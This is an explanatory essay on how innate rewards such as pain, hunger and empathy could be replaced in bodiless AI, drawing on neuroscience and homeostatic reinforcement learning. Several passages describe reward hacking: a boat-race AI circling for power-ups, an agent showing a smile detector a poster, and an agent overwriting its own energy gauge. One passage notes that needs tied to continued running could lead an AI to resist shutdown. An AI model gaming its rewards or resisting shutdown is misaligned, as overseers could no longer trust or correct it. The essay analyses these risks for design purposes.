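# Replacing the body's innate reward signals in an AI without a body

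## How a bodily signal becomes a reward, and a reward becomes a value

An innate reward is a reward or penalty whose conditions come from the genome, or from the designer of an artificial system, rather than from learning. Neuroscientists also use the terms "primary reward" and "innate drive". Pain is bad the first time it happens, and food is good to a hungry newborn. Adults also care about money, friendship, justice and the safety of strangers. A number of researchers think these later concerns grow out of innate rewards through learning, and some of them propose giving an AI similar innate rewards in the hope that it will develop similar concerns.

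Most human innate rewards respond to events in the body, or to the sight, sound and touch of other people. A program running on a server has no skin, stomach or tongue, so some other signal would have to trigger anything like these rewards.

### A burned hand

A toddler puts a hand on a hot stove. The heat damages the skin, and nerve endings there respond. This is the trigger, the event or sensor reading that sets off an innate reward. The pain that follows is the innate reward, here a penalty, and the child doesn't have to learn to find it unpleasant.

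A few days later the child reaches toward the stove and stops short, although nothing hurts. The child's brain now predicts pain from the sight of the stove, and that prediction changes what the child does. Some years later, the same child winces when a younger brother reaches for a hot pan, although the older child's own hand is in no danger. If that concern for the brother lasts and extends to other people and dangers, it is a downstream value, meaning a lasting preference or concern that learning builds on top of innate rewards.

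These steps are not equally well supported. Learning to avoid the stove is ordinary animal learning. The wince is harder to explain, and no experiment has directly tested the theory of it that matters most for AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, attributes such reactions to what he calls Sympathy Reward. On his view, a person gets a reward from thinking that a friend feels pleasure and a penalty from thinking that the friend feels displeasure, but he has only sketched how the circuit behind this works.

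If he is right, the burn taught the child what stoves do and what a burn feels like, but the child's wince for the brother also depends on a separate innate reward. A child who lacked that reward might protect its own hand very well and be indifferent to the brother's. So a good replacement for pain would not necessarily produce compassion.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its situation changes, and a reward function returns a number, positive for good results and negative for bad ones. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behavior so that the agent collects more reward over time.

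The reward function can be very small. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero, whose reward function returns +1 to the winner of a game and −1 to the loser. All of the program's strategy developed from that. But the rewards can't all be zero. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026) points out that MuZero, another game-playing program, would then emit random outputs forever.

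Rewards often arrive some time after the decision that led to them, so many agents also learn a value function, V, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. (This is a technical sense of "value", narrower than a downstream value.) The simplest method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate after every step. The agent moves from situation s to situation s′, receives reward r, and computes a reward prediction error:

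δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The agent then shifts V(s) by some fraction of δ.

Suppose, in the stove example, that a burn counts as −10, the fraction is one half, γ is 1 and every estimate starts at zero. The first time, the child sees the stove, reaches and burns a hand. The prediction error at the burn is −10, so the estimate for reaching falls to −5, while the estimate for seeing the stove stays at zero. The second time, the child sees the stove and begins to reach. Nothing has hurt yet, so r is zero, but the child has moved from a situation worth 0 to one worth −5. The error is −5, so the penalty now extends back to the sight of the stove, whose estimate falls to −2.5.

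Brains appear to do something close to this. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of how neuroscience might help make AI safer, reviews the evidence that dopamine neurons change their firing when an unexpected reward arrives or an expected one fails to. δ behaves the same way in the equation. The paper also lists several ways the brain's rewards differ from the textbook r. The brain generates its rewards internally, even when an experimenter controls the juice an animal receives. Reward has many components, including food, water, sleep, sex, parental care and affection. Many of them serve homeostasis, keeping internal quantities near the levels the organism needs, so water stops being rewarding once thirst has gone. The set of components also changes over a lifetime.

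Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that how learned rewards grow out of innate ones is still an open question. Their best-understood case is birdsong. A young songbird memorizes an older tutor's song and then practices. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note comes out better than expected and fire less when it comes out worse. The genome can't contain the tutor's particular song, so the bird's brain must be computing a reward from something it has learned. This lends some support to the idea that innate machinery can end up serving a learned standard, but a songbird's standard of pitch is very different from a person's sense of justice.

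### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

In a series of posts first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes where in the brain this happens. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. On his account, it starts life producing output useless to the animal and becomes useful only through learning. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits come from the genome, and they run reflexes and issue innate rewards.

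The division would explain how animals with similar brains come to want different things. The human and squirrel cortex may run roughly similar learning algorithms, but in Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, the human brainstem sends a reward for high social status and the squirrel brainstem sends one for burying nuts in the fall.

Mice flee from an expanding dark shape overhead, which usually means a bird of prey. Byrnes argues that the genome can't connect the visual cortex to the circuit for running away, because the visual cortex learns its patterns from scratch and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will end up responding to dark expanding shapes, if any do. So the brainstem needs its own crude visual system, the superior colliculus, with detectors that the genome can specify. Byrnes's list of such built-in cues in humans includes heights, snakes, the taste of nutritious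 food, the sound of screaming and the feel of pain.

Built-in detectors work for shapes and tastes but not for concepts like "colleague" or "debt". An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague whose work he admires. The Steering Subsystem produces much of that feeling, yet it has no representation of a scientist or of admiration. This is the grounding problem, the difficulty of connecting a fixed reward circuit to the right concept in a learned model whose concepts carry no labels.

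Byrnes's answer is the short-term predictor, which he also calls a Thought Assessor, the name used in the Asterisk essay. Each predictor is a circuit that receives input from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict one particular innate reaction. For example, when a hot stove makes someone flinch, the flinch predictor strengthens the inputs that were active just beforehand and would have helped to predict the flinch. Some of those inputs come from neurons that represent stoves. After enough experience, the thought of touching a stove activates the predictor, which signals to the Steering Subsystem that a flinch is coming, even though that subsystem has no concept of a stove. Byrnes suspects that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of these predictors. One of them estimates valence, a signed quantity for how good or bad a thought is to the agent.

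### How good is the evidence?

Byrnes presents the division as a hypothesis and offers four kinds of support for it in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026).

If the cortex is useless until it learns, then whatever a newborn does well must come from somewhere else. Some developmental researchers agree. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. But the data are easy to misread. Even a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn, and researchers have disagreed for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue.

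Byrnes also notes that the regions of the cortex that handle vision, language and planning look like variations on a single design, which makes sense if one learning algorithm receives different data in different places. He makes a further argument from the cerebellum, where about 50 billion granule cells mix incoming signals. He thinks the fine detail of the mixing is random, partly because a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify it, and an animal can't use randomly mixed signals until it learns to interpret them.

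He is confident mostly because he has assumed the hypothesis for years while trying to explain facts about psychology and neuroscience, and he keeps finding explanations that satisfy him. It's reasonable for him to be confident on that basis, but it's hard for anyone else to weigh, since a flexible enough framework can fit a lot of facts.

A more recent argument comes from counting types of cell. Chen and Macosko report that, in complete atlases of the mouse brain, the greatest variety lies in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types with modest local variation. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex, the seat of higher thought, to be especially rich in cell types, and one well-known estimate put the number there as high as 1,000. Chen and Macosko interpret the pattern as reflecting two ways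 of growing. A general learning system can expand by copying a module, whereas a collection of special-purpose circuits has to add new parts for each new job. Swallowing alone requires a circuit that activates dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing.

The finding fits Byrnes's division well, but it would also fit any theory in which the hypothalamus and brainstem do many unrelated innate jobs. It doesn't establish that the cortex learns from scratch, because a small set of cell types could still have innately arranged connections. The interpretation also isn't independent of Byrnes, since Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the subsystem concept.

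Stimulation experiments seem more relevant because they test whether particular circuits produce particular drives. Chen and Macosko cite rodent studies in which activating specific groups of cells causes thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of social isolation. In human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain and hypothalamus has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. The human reports are case studies, so they can show that a circuit can produce a feeling but not how the feeling normally arises.

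Many researchers reject this account. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the cortex contains innate modules, and others compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network. Byrnes is unsure how far his view is from the mainstream, and the sympathetic Asterisk essay calls his theory "far from validated in its details". The disagreement matters for AI because, if people are born with something like a concept of a person already in the cortex, an engineer who copied only the innate rewards would leave out part of what human values develop from.

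### From brains to AI

Mineault and colleagues propose to infer the human brain's reward functions and implement selected ones in AI systems, leaving out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. They illustrate the possible benefits with the thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because its only goal is to make them. An agent with prosocial rewards would avoid causing mass suffering, and one with homeostatic drives would get less reward from each additional paperclip.

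The first step is to find out what the reward functions are, and the roadmap describes several methods. Researchers could trace the circuits directly, which is most practical in flies and mice. They could also use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from an agent's behavior to the rewards that would explain it, but this works only on small problems, and many different reward functions can explain the same behavior. A third method starts from the dopamine signal. Rearranging the equation above gives r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s), so a scientist who could measure the prediction error and knew the value estimates could in principle recover the reward. In practice, dopamine signals are varied and depend on the animal's internal state. The rewards behind social instincts, affection and parental care are the ones an AI developer would most want, but they are also among the least understood.

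Byrnes has a related plan for what he calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns by methods like the brain's. Its source code would have a "reward function slot" where programmers could write anything. He thinks they should try an edited version of human social instincts. This version would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, his name for the case in which the other person is thinking about you, but leave out reward for the suffering of enemies. Byrnes warns against copying the instincts slavishly, because they have only operated in people who grew up in a human body and a human culture, and an AI will fall outside the human range in several ways. He also says that nobody yet knows what code would work.

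All of this depends on the kind of AI that people build. The Asterisk essay concedes that if large language models reach general intelligence by their present route, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

Byrnes is fairly relaxed about the missing body. In his announcement of the revised series, he writes that if intelligence turns out to need a body, programmers can supply a virtual one, with virtual hormones if necessary. He mentions the Irish author Christopher Nolan, who wrote acclaimed books despite lifelong quadriplegia. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence requires a working body, but a weaker reply to the same claim about values. A person with quadriplegia can still be hungry, taste food, see faces and hear voices, and so keeps most of the triggers that matter for social life, while an AI would start with none of them.

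### What a substitute has to supply

The burn is a trigger that provides several things together. A substitute trigger, meaning any signal that replaces a bodily trigger in a system without the sensor, may provide only some of them.

- A sensor. Nerve endings in the skin respond to heat and damage whether or not the child understands stoves.
- A fixed verdict. The burn is bad from the outset, and no argument or experience is needed to make it so.
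- Dependence on the body's current state. Food is worth more to a hungry animal. Hunger also affects other signals: in Byrnes's account, a circuit that responds to undernourishment reduces sensitivity to pain as well as making food more rewarding.
- A teaching signal at the right moment. The penalty arrives while the hand is on the stove, so the child's predictors connect it with the stove and not with whatever happened an hour later.

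A program that detects faces in video can serve as a sensor, and Byrnes expects ordinary machine learning to be adequate for detecting faces and speech. But the detector's output doesn't count as good or bad until a programmer attaches a reward to it, and it doesn't depend on any bodily state. A simulated energy level that runs down over time gives the agent a changing internal state, but it measures nothing outside the program. A user's written complaint the next day may be an excellent assessment of what the agent did, but it comes far too late to teach the agent which of its thousand actions was the bad one.

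Even a substitute with all four features might fail to produce the value that the original helps to shape. A substitute preserves a value if the agent later acts on that value in new situations, including those where the substitute's reading doesn't match what it stands for.

Chen and Macosko collect some cases in which a signal no longer serves its purpose. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants' timing shifts but the caribou's does not. People innately like calorie-dense food, and refined sugar satisfies that liking but harms their health. An AI that was supposed to win a boat race drove in circles collecting power-ups instead, because that earned a higher score. As the sugar case shows, the original human signals can mislead too, so it would be unfair to demand that a substitute never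 do so.

Suppose a developer wants an AI to care about people's happiness and rewards it whenever a classifier detects a smile. In ordinary conditions, an agent that cares about the people and an agent that cares about the classifier's output will behave similarly, because both will try to please whoever is in front of the camera. But if someone leaves a poster of a smiling face within reach, the second agent can show the camera the poster instead. Good behavior during training is therefore weak evidence that the agent cares about happiness, and a useful experiment has to deliberately include cases where there is a smile without happiness or happiness without a smile.

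## Hunger, thirst and other needs, and their simulated replacements

Hunger signals, like a smile detector, can give a false reading. Neuroscientists can make a well-fed mouse's brain register starvation, or a starving mouse's brain register relief, and then watch what the animal does and learns. These experiments show in some detail how a need becomes a reward. Programmers have used a mathematical theory of this process to give simulated needs to agents that have no body.

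### Hunger in a mouse

A small group of cells in the hypothalamus, called AgRP neurons after a protein they make, becomes more active as the body runs short of energy. Activating these neurons artificially makes a full mouse eat voraciously, and silencing them makes a hungry mouse stop eating.

*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reports that mice avoided activation of their AgRP neurons, which produce hunger, and came to prefer flavors and places paired with silencing those neurons. Such a flavor preference is about the simplest kind of downstream value. Activating neurons that produce thirst also taught avoidance. Hunger therefore seems to work as a penalty that lasts as long as the shortage of food, and a mouse learns to like whatever was present when the penalty eased.

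AgRP neurons go quiet within seconds of a mouse seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite, which is odd if they drive eating. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) investigated this in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. They stimulated these neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, turned the light off, and then offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and delaying the food by half an hour barely weakened the effect.

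Thirst worked differently. Mice licked at water about 508 times while experimenters stimulated their thirst neurons, compared with 3 times for controls, but an hour of stimulation before the water arrived made no difference. Chen and colleagues also concluded that activity in hunger neurons is positively reinforcing, nearly the opposite of the 2015 result.

A preprint from October 2026 suggests how both results could be right. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) activated AgRP neurons while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. With no food around, the overall dopamine level didn't rise. When food appeared, the dopamine response was much larger than usual, while the response to cocaine was smaller. On this account, hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes eating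 far more rewarding. The response to food also depended on experience, since unfamiliar chocolate-flavored pellets produced only a modest response at first and a much larger one once the mice knew what they were.

*A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AgRP neurons encode a predicted deficit, which is the body's present energy shortage adjusted for what the animal expects to happen next. Their activity dropped when a hungry mouse set off toward food and rose when the food became inaccessible. Activity in a second population, in the lateral hypothalamus, was more like motivation to get a particular piece of food, and it didn't respond when the food became inaccessible. Each test used only four to six mice, so the details may change. Even so, a program that represents hunger as one number that counts down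 greatly simplifies the biological system.

### From a shortage to a reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a reward function for needs that a program can compute. Their agent has several internal levels h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood sugar and body temperature. Each has a setpoint h*, the level that the body needs. The drive D measures how far the levels are from their setpoints:

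D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an event is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so the reward is positive when the event brings the body closer to its setpoints and negative when it takes the body further away.

Suppose energy is the only level, n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is then the square of the deviation from the setpoint. An agent 40 units below its energy setpoint has a drive of 1,600. A meal worth 20 units reduces the drive to 400, which gives a reward of 1,200. A second identical meal reduces the drive to zero and gives a reward of 400. A third takes the agent 20 units past its setpoint, which raises the drive to 400 and gives a reward of −400.

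This is why the same meal is worth less each time and eventually becomes a penalty, whereas a point in a video game is worth the same however many the player already has. Any setpoint produces a penalty for overshooting, but the decline from 1,200 to 400 depends on the exponents. If n and m were equal, each unit of energy would be worth the same until the agent was full. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 because this reproduces several animal behaviors.

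An urgent need makes other rewards less attractive. Suppose the agent is 20 units short of food and 40 units short of water. Without the thirst, closing the food deficit would earn a reward of 400. With the thirst, it lowers the drive only from about 1,649 to 1,600, so the reward is 49. The formula also makes the agent cautious. Suppose it is 40 units short of food and can choose either a certain meal of 20 units or a coin flip for 40 units or nothing. The certain meal earns 1,200, while the coin flip averages 800.

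Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent maximizing this reward also minimizes its deviations from the setpoints over time, if it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so a path that nearly starves the agent gets the same total reward as a comfortable one with the same endpoints.

The same arithmetic removes the incentive for an agent to make itself hungry so that it can enjoy a meal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would lose 400 in reward by falling 20 units below its setpoint and regain only 360 by recovering one step later. If a programmer rewarded meals but forgot to penalize getting hungry, the agent would have a reason to starve and feed itself in a loop, much as the boat-racing AI circled for power-ups.

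A learning agent can also act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm up in advance. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. In the model, warming up early brings the most reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, add that such an agent may temporarily accept a larger deviation from its set point, as the body does when it runs a fever to fight an infection.

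An agent that foresees shortages has a reason to stockpile even when its current needs are met, as long as the stock doesn't count toward its internal level. This weakens Mineault and colleagues' hope that homeostatic drives would restrain a paperclip-making AI. Each additional unit brings less reward if the agent consumes it today, but the agent can save it for later, just as people with full stomachs still fill their pantries. To limit what an agent acquires, a designer would need to give the stockpile a setpoint as well.

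### Measuring the need

In the formula, the reward depends on how much the meal actually changes the body. An animal can't wait for digestion to find out, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that it uses an estimate based on taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck at a key for water. Those that received the water in the mouth learned to peck, but those that received the same amount through a tube into the stomach didn't. Yet it took the same amount of water to satisfy an animal either way. It seems the mouth supplies the reward and the rest of the body determines when the need is over.

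Animals seek saccharin because it tastes sweet, even though it has no calories. The proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable holds only if the taste-based estimate of a food's benefit is right on average, so a designer who copies the formula also has to find a reliable measurement.

A robot can easily measure its battery charge, but a language model in a data center doesn't have to find its own electricity. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) lists other things an artificial agent could monitor, including computational load, heat, strain on its motors, its prediction errors and its own uncertainty. A language model could also monitor how much memory it has left, since it can take in only a limited amount of text at once and may lose track of earlier work when a long task reaches that limit.

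Some of these simulated needs could encourage unwanted behavior. An agent rewarded for keeping its prediction errors low can stay in places where nothing unexpected happens. One rewarded for being certain can avoid hard questions or become overconfident. Candia-Rivera expects such problems and lists excessive avoidance and indecision among the possible failures. An agent rewarded for reducing its computational load can do so most easily by thinking less.

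A programmer can also use an invented energy level that falls by a fixed amount at every step, as most of the experiments on homeostatic agents do. This gives the programmer full control over how the need behaves. (Some researchers borrow a reading from a human body instead, such as a person's pulse.)

Laptops measure their own temperature and battery charge, but people don't regard these readings as hunger. Candia-Rivera argues that a reading counts as interoceptive only if it shows how close the system is to some limit on its continued working, affects which actions the system chooses, and takes part in regulation over both short and long periods. By this standard the origin of the signal doesn't matter, so an invented energy level could qualify if the program were built so that running out of energy had consequences.

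### Does anything have to be at stake?

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in 2019 for building machines around homeostasis, and Man has since tested some of these ideas in simulation. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) hold that the quantities an agent regulates shouldn't be arbitrary, because in living things they are fundamental to staying alive and functioning. They also say that a homeostatic agent has a vulnerable body, and define vulnerability as a loop in which the agent's internal state affects its ability to maintain that state. For example, a starving animal is too weak to hunt, so it becomes hungrier.

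If an agent depends on a quantity to function, such as battery charge, a wrong reading has consequences that somebody will eventually notice. An agent with a real battery and a broken gauge, for example, stops moving. If the quantity is invented, it may be impossible to tell a wrong reading from a right one, because there may be no fact about the agent's energy beyond the number in memory.

A learning algorithm receives only observations and rewards, so two agents that receive the same ones will learn the same behavior, even if one has a real battery and the other a simulated one. Vulnerability can change what an agent learns only if the consequences of neglecting its needs appear in its observations or rewards, and a simulation can include those consequences too. Man and Damasio's argument about vulnerability may still matter to the separate question of whether a machine could have feelings.

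Vulnerability also gives less protection than one might expect against an agent that alters its own gauge. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, 40 units short of energy, finds an action that overwrites the reading with the setpoint. If the program computes the reward from the reading, the agent immediately receives 1,600, more than it would get from a meal of 20 units. Its real battery then runs down and it stops. But under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an agent at its setpoint can't expect any further reward, so it loses none by stopping, and the learning algorithm would record the overwrite as a success.

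Animals face a version of this problem with saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. An animal that found the taste completely satisfying would starve, so evolution selects against that response. A developer could get a similar effect by discarding agents whose batteries run out, adding a large penalty for running out, or computing the reward in a part of the system that the agent can't reach. The last option doesn't stop the agent from manipulating the sensor, because an agent that can't edit its temperature reading may still be able to put ice on the thermometer.

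### Proposals for language models

In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, Damasio and colleagues want to give internal needs to models that process text, images and video. They distinguish external embodiment, which is acting in a physical or virtual world, from internal embodiment, which is continuously modeling and regulating one's own state. Robotics has given AI a good deal of external embodiment, but they say that nobody had yet applied internal embodiment, in the biological sense, to these models.

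They suggest adding variables such as energy, thermal stress and arousal, which would change over time and alter what is rewarding for the model. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body.’*, an announcement of a later version of the paper, gives uncertainty, processing load and confidence as examples, which are further from biology. In it, the senior author Marco Iacoboni says that a system without internal costs has no reason of its own to avoid overconfident errors or resist manipulation.

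Needs might not supply such reasons. Hunger and exhaustion are internal penalties, but they often make people more careless or easier to manipulate. A penalty for confident errors would directly address overconfidence, but developers can already train with one without describing it as a bodily state. The proposal has more to offer if a persistent internal state makes a model's behavior steadier across situations its training didn't cover, which could be tested.

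Kadambi and colleagues outline some tests but report no results from them. In a simulated homeostatic task, a model would have an energy level, a temperature and stressors such as pain, and would have to rest or look for food even when this conflicted with its assigned goal. In a prosocial task, several models would be placed in an environment where one's internal state affects another's, to test whether they help or share. Kadambi and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, all testing of embodiment in multimodal models so far had focused primarily on external embodiment.

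Results on the first task would be hard to interpret because a language model is trained on a lot of text about hungry people. If its prompt says that its energy is at 5%, it may look for food because a hungry character would. Kadambi and colleagues similarly note that a model can keep up a persona without estimating any internal state. A better test would vary the energy level without mentioning it in words, or give the model an unfamiliar need with an invented name, so that it couldn't rely on stories about hunger.

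A high score may not be desirable, because the test favors a model that puts its own stability ahead of its task. That priority is healthy in an animal, but a company that wants to switch a model off or reduce its computing power might prefer a model without it. Any need that requires the system to keep running gives it some reason to resist being stopped. Developers could avoid this by choosing needs that a shutdown doesn't frustrate, which would rule out most biological ones.

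Candia-Rivera's framework is more specific about the mechanism. Each internal variable has a preferred range, and the agent pays a cost c for leaving it:

reward = task reward − λc

The weight λ sets how much the internal state matters compared with the task. Keramati and Gutkin's agent gains or loses reward when its state changes, whereas this agent keeps losing reward while its state is outside the range. It loses nothing within the range, so it has no reason to improve its state further at the expense of the task.

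Candia-Rivera suggests that the penalty may prevent success at the task from making up for internal breakdown. Subtracting the penalty from the task reward can't guarantee that alone. If the penalty is 10 and the reward is 50, the agent still gains 40 by damaging itself. The protection would have to come from a layer that the framework's full design adds, which puts stability first as a hard constraint. The design also has a component that predicts future threats to the agent's stability and another that directs exploration.

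The framework's equations allow internal trouble to make the agent either less adventurous, as when a sick animal stays in its burrow, or more adventurous, as when a starving one tries unfamiliar food. The designer must choose between them. Candia-Rivera proposes comparing the full system with versions that lack one or two of its parts, and predicts that the full system will do best on tasks that require stability, adaptation and exploration together. The article is a review and doesn't report such a comparison.

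### One agent's hunger and another's reward

Yoshida and Man have already run something like the prosocial test on simple simulated agents. They started from an experiment in which a capuchin monkey with food would share it through a mesh with a neighbor that had none. Their first simulation has two agents, the Possessor and the Partner. At each step, the Possessor can eat or pass food to the Partner, which cannot get food on its own. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

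The researchers trained the Possessor under four conditions. In the first, its reward depended only on its own energy. In the second, which they call cognitive empathy, it could also observe the Partner's energy. In the third, affective empathy, it couldn't observe the Partner's energy, but its drive included the Partner's:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The fourth condition combined observation with coupling. There were 20 training runs for each.

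A Possessor without coupling rarely passed food, even when it could see that the Partner was hungry. With coupling, it kept both agents fed. A coupled Possessor that couldn't observe the Partner passed food often, regardless of the Partner's hunger, while one that could observe the Partner was more likely to pass food when the Partner was hungry.

This result follows from the size of the rewards. An agent's drive is about 3.00 when its energy is low and about 0.05 when it is high, so restoring its energy reduces the drive by 2.94. For a coupled Possessor, feeding a hungry Partner is worth half of that, or 1.47. If the Possessor is already well fed, eating again only protects it from a 10% chance of losing 2.94, which is worth about 0.29, so passing the food is clearly better. Without coupling, passing is worth nothing and eating is worth at least 0.29. Yoshida and Man point out that eating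 is then always the best action, so it was certain before training began that observation alone would fail in this environment.

The other two environments require more from the agents. In the second, the Possessor moves along a row of five positions, with food at one end and the trapped Partner at the other. Energy falls by 0.003 per step, and a piece of food adds 0.1, which lasts the Partner 33 steps. A delivery and the walk back take about ten. In the third, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and either can feed the other. Accidents occasionally drop an agent's energy to −0.7, which leaves it unable to move. The episode ends if either agent's energy falls below −1, so the other agent has roughly 300 steps to bring food. Only coupled agents learned to carry out these rescues.

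The two-dimensional field is the only one of the three environments with vulnerability in Yoshida and Man's sense, since low energy there makes it harder to get food. Vulnerability made no visible difference to the pattern, as an agent that might need rescuing itself still didn't learn to rescue others unless their energy counted in its reward. The experiments weren't designed to isolate vulnerability, but they don't support the idea that being vulnerable is enough to make an agent considerate.

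In all of these simulations, the program gave the Possessor or its reward function the Partner's exact energy level. Animals cannot observe each other's energy levels directly, so Yoshida and Man added a version with emotional expressions. A fixed network, identical in both agents, turned each agent's energy level into a list of five numbers that the other could see. The Possessor trained a decoder to infer its own energy level from its own expressions, then applied the decoder to the Partner's expressions. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of five positions, with 95% confidence intervals.

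| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observes the decoded energy level | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled, no observation | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled, observes the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupled, observes the decoded energy level | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its setpoint and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the agents in the first two rows gave almost no help. Coupling increased survival at least sixfold when the decoder was trained. Observation may have increased it a little further, but the intervals overlap.

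In the right-hand column, the decoder is untrained, so it produces an essentially arbitrary number from the Partner's expression. Coupling the Possessor to that number still kept the pair alive for over 1,000 steps on average, which Yoshida and Man didn't expect and can't fully explain. The result means that an agent in a simple world can be fairly helpful while responding to something other than its partner's need.

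### Is the coupling the value?

Yoshida and Man describe prosocial behavior as emerging from homeostatic agents. The agents did learn the routes, the timing and the rescues, but the researchers built concern for the Partner into the reward equation from the start, with a weight they set at 0.5. A negative weight would have given the same agents a reason to keep their partners hungry.

That objection isn't fatal, because every innate reward has to be supplied by something. If Byrnes is right about Sympathy Reward, humans also start with a term for other people's feelings, and evolution set its weight. The experiment then shows that a short, hand-written term can produce fairly elaborate helping. It is much weaker evidence that caring about others grows out of having needs of one's own, because the agents had needs in all four conditions but helped only in the two that included the extra term.

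Homeostasis affects the kind of help an agent gives. An agent rewarded for every piece of food it delivered would keep delivering food forever. A coupled agent loses reward if it pushes its partner past the setpoint, so if it reads the partner's state accurately, it learns to stop when the partner has had enough.

The version with expressions has the same weakness as the smile detector, but it never shows in the simulated worlds because no available action changes the Partner's expression without feeding the Partner. The decoder works only because both agents turn energy into expressions in the same way, so an AI with an invented energy level would learn nothing about a hungry person's face by studying its own outputs.

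To find out whether the agents had acquired a value, researchers could set the weight to zero after training and let learning continue. In the first environment, eating would become the best action again, and the helping should fade. This test may be too harsh, since nobody tests a person's kindness by switching off their innate rewards. A fairer experiment would give the Partner a second need that the coupling leaves out, such as thirst, and check whether an agent trained only on its partner's hunger ever brings it water.

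## Pain and taste

Hunger changes how rewarding a meal is, but pain and taste depend less on the state of the body. Their receptors respond to particular events, such as heat on the skin or sugar on the tongue, and from birth the brain treats most of those events as good or bad. Research on people and mice suggests that pain involves much more than a sensor and a rule that gives the sensor's output a plus or minus sign, so it is probably harder to copy than it first seems. The research also suggests that an AI may be able to do without taste altogether.

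### From the skin to the brain

Nociceptors are nerve endings that respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to injure tissue. When a child touches a hot stove, nociceptors in the hand send a signal along the arm to the spinal cord, where a reflex circuit starts to pull the hand away. Other nerve cells carry the signal to the brainstem and the thalamus, which relays it to the cortex. The hand usually begins to move before the child feels the burn.

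Different parts of the cortex handle different aspects of pain. The sensory side covers where the pain is, how strong it is and whether it burns or stabs. *Supraspinal Mechanisms Underlying Ocular Pain*, a review of how the brain processes eye pain, assigns this side to the thalamus, the somatosensory cortex (which maps the surface of the body) and the insula (a region deep in the side of the brain).

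The unpleasantness seems to depend partly on other regions. According to *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a review of the neurobiology of pain, damage to the anterior cingulate cortex reduces the emotional and motivational part of pain but spares the sensory part. The review also notes that strokes in the thalamus frequently cause lasting pain, which patients feel in a healthy part of the body.

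### Pain that doesn't bother anyone

In 1928 the physicians Schilder and Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull anywhere on her body but didn't find painful stimuli unpleasant. When they pricked, pinched or struck her, she hardly reacted and never tried to get away. Neurologists call this condition pain asymbolia. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30.

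The best-known group is six stroke patients whom Berthier and colleagues described in 1988. *Pain suffering and the self*, which reviews these cases, stresses that the patients could feel what was happening to their bodies, but it didn't seem to matter to them. They also ignored threatening gestures, and five of the six ignored verbal threats. Berthier's team added that the patients "seemed incapable of learning appropriate escape or protective behaviors."

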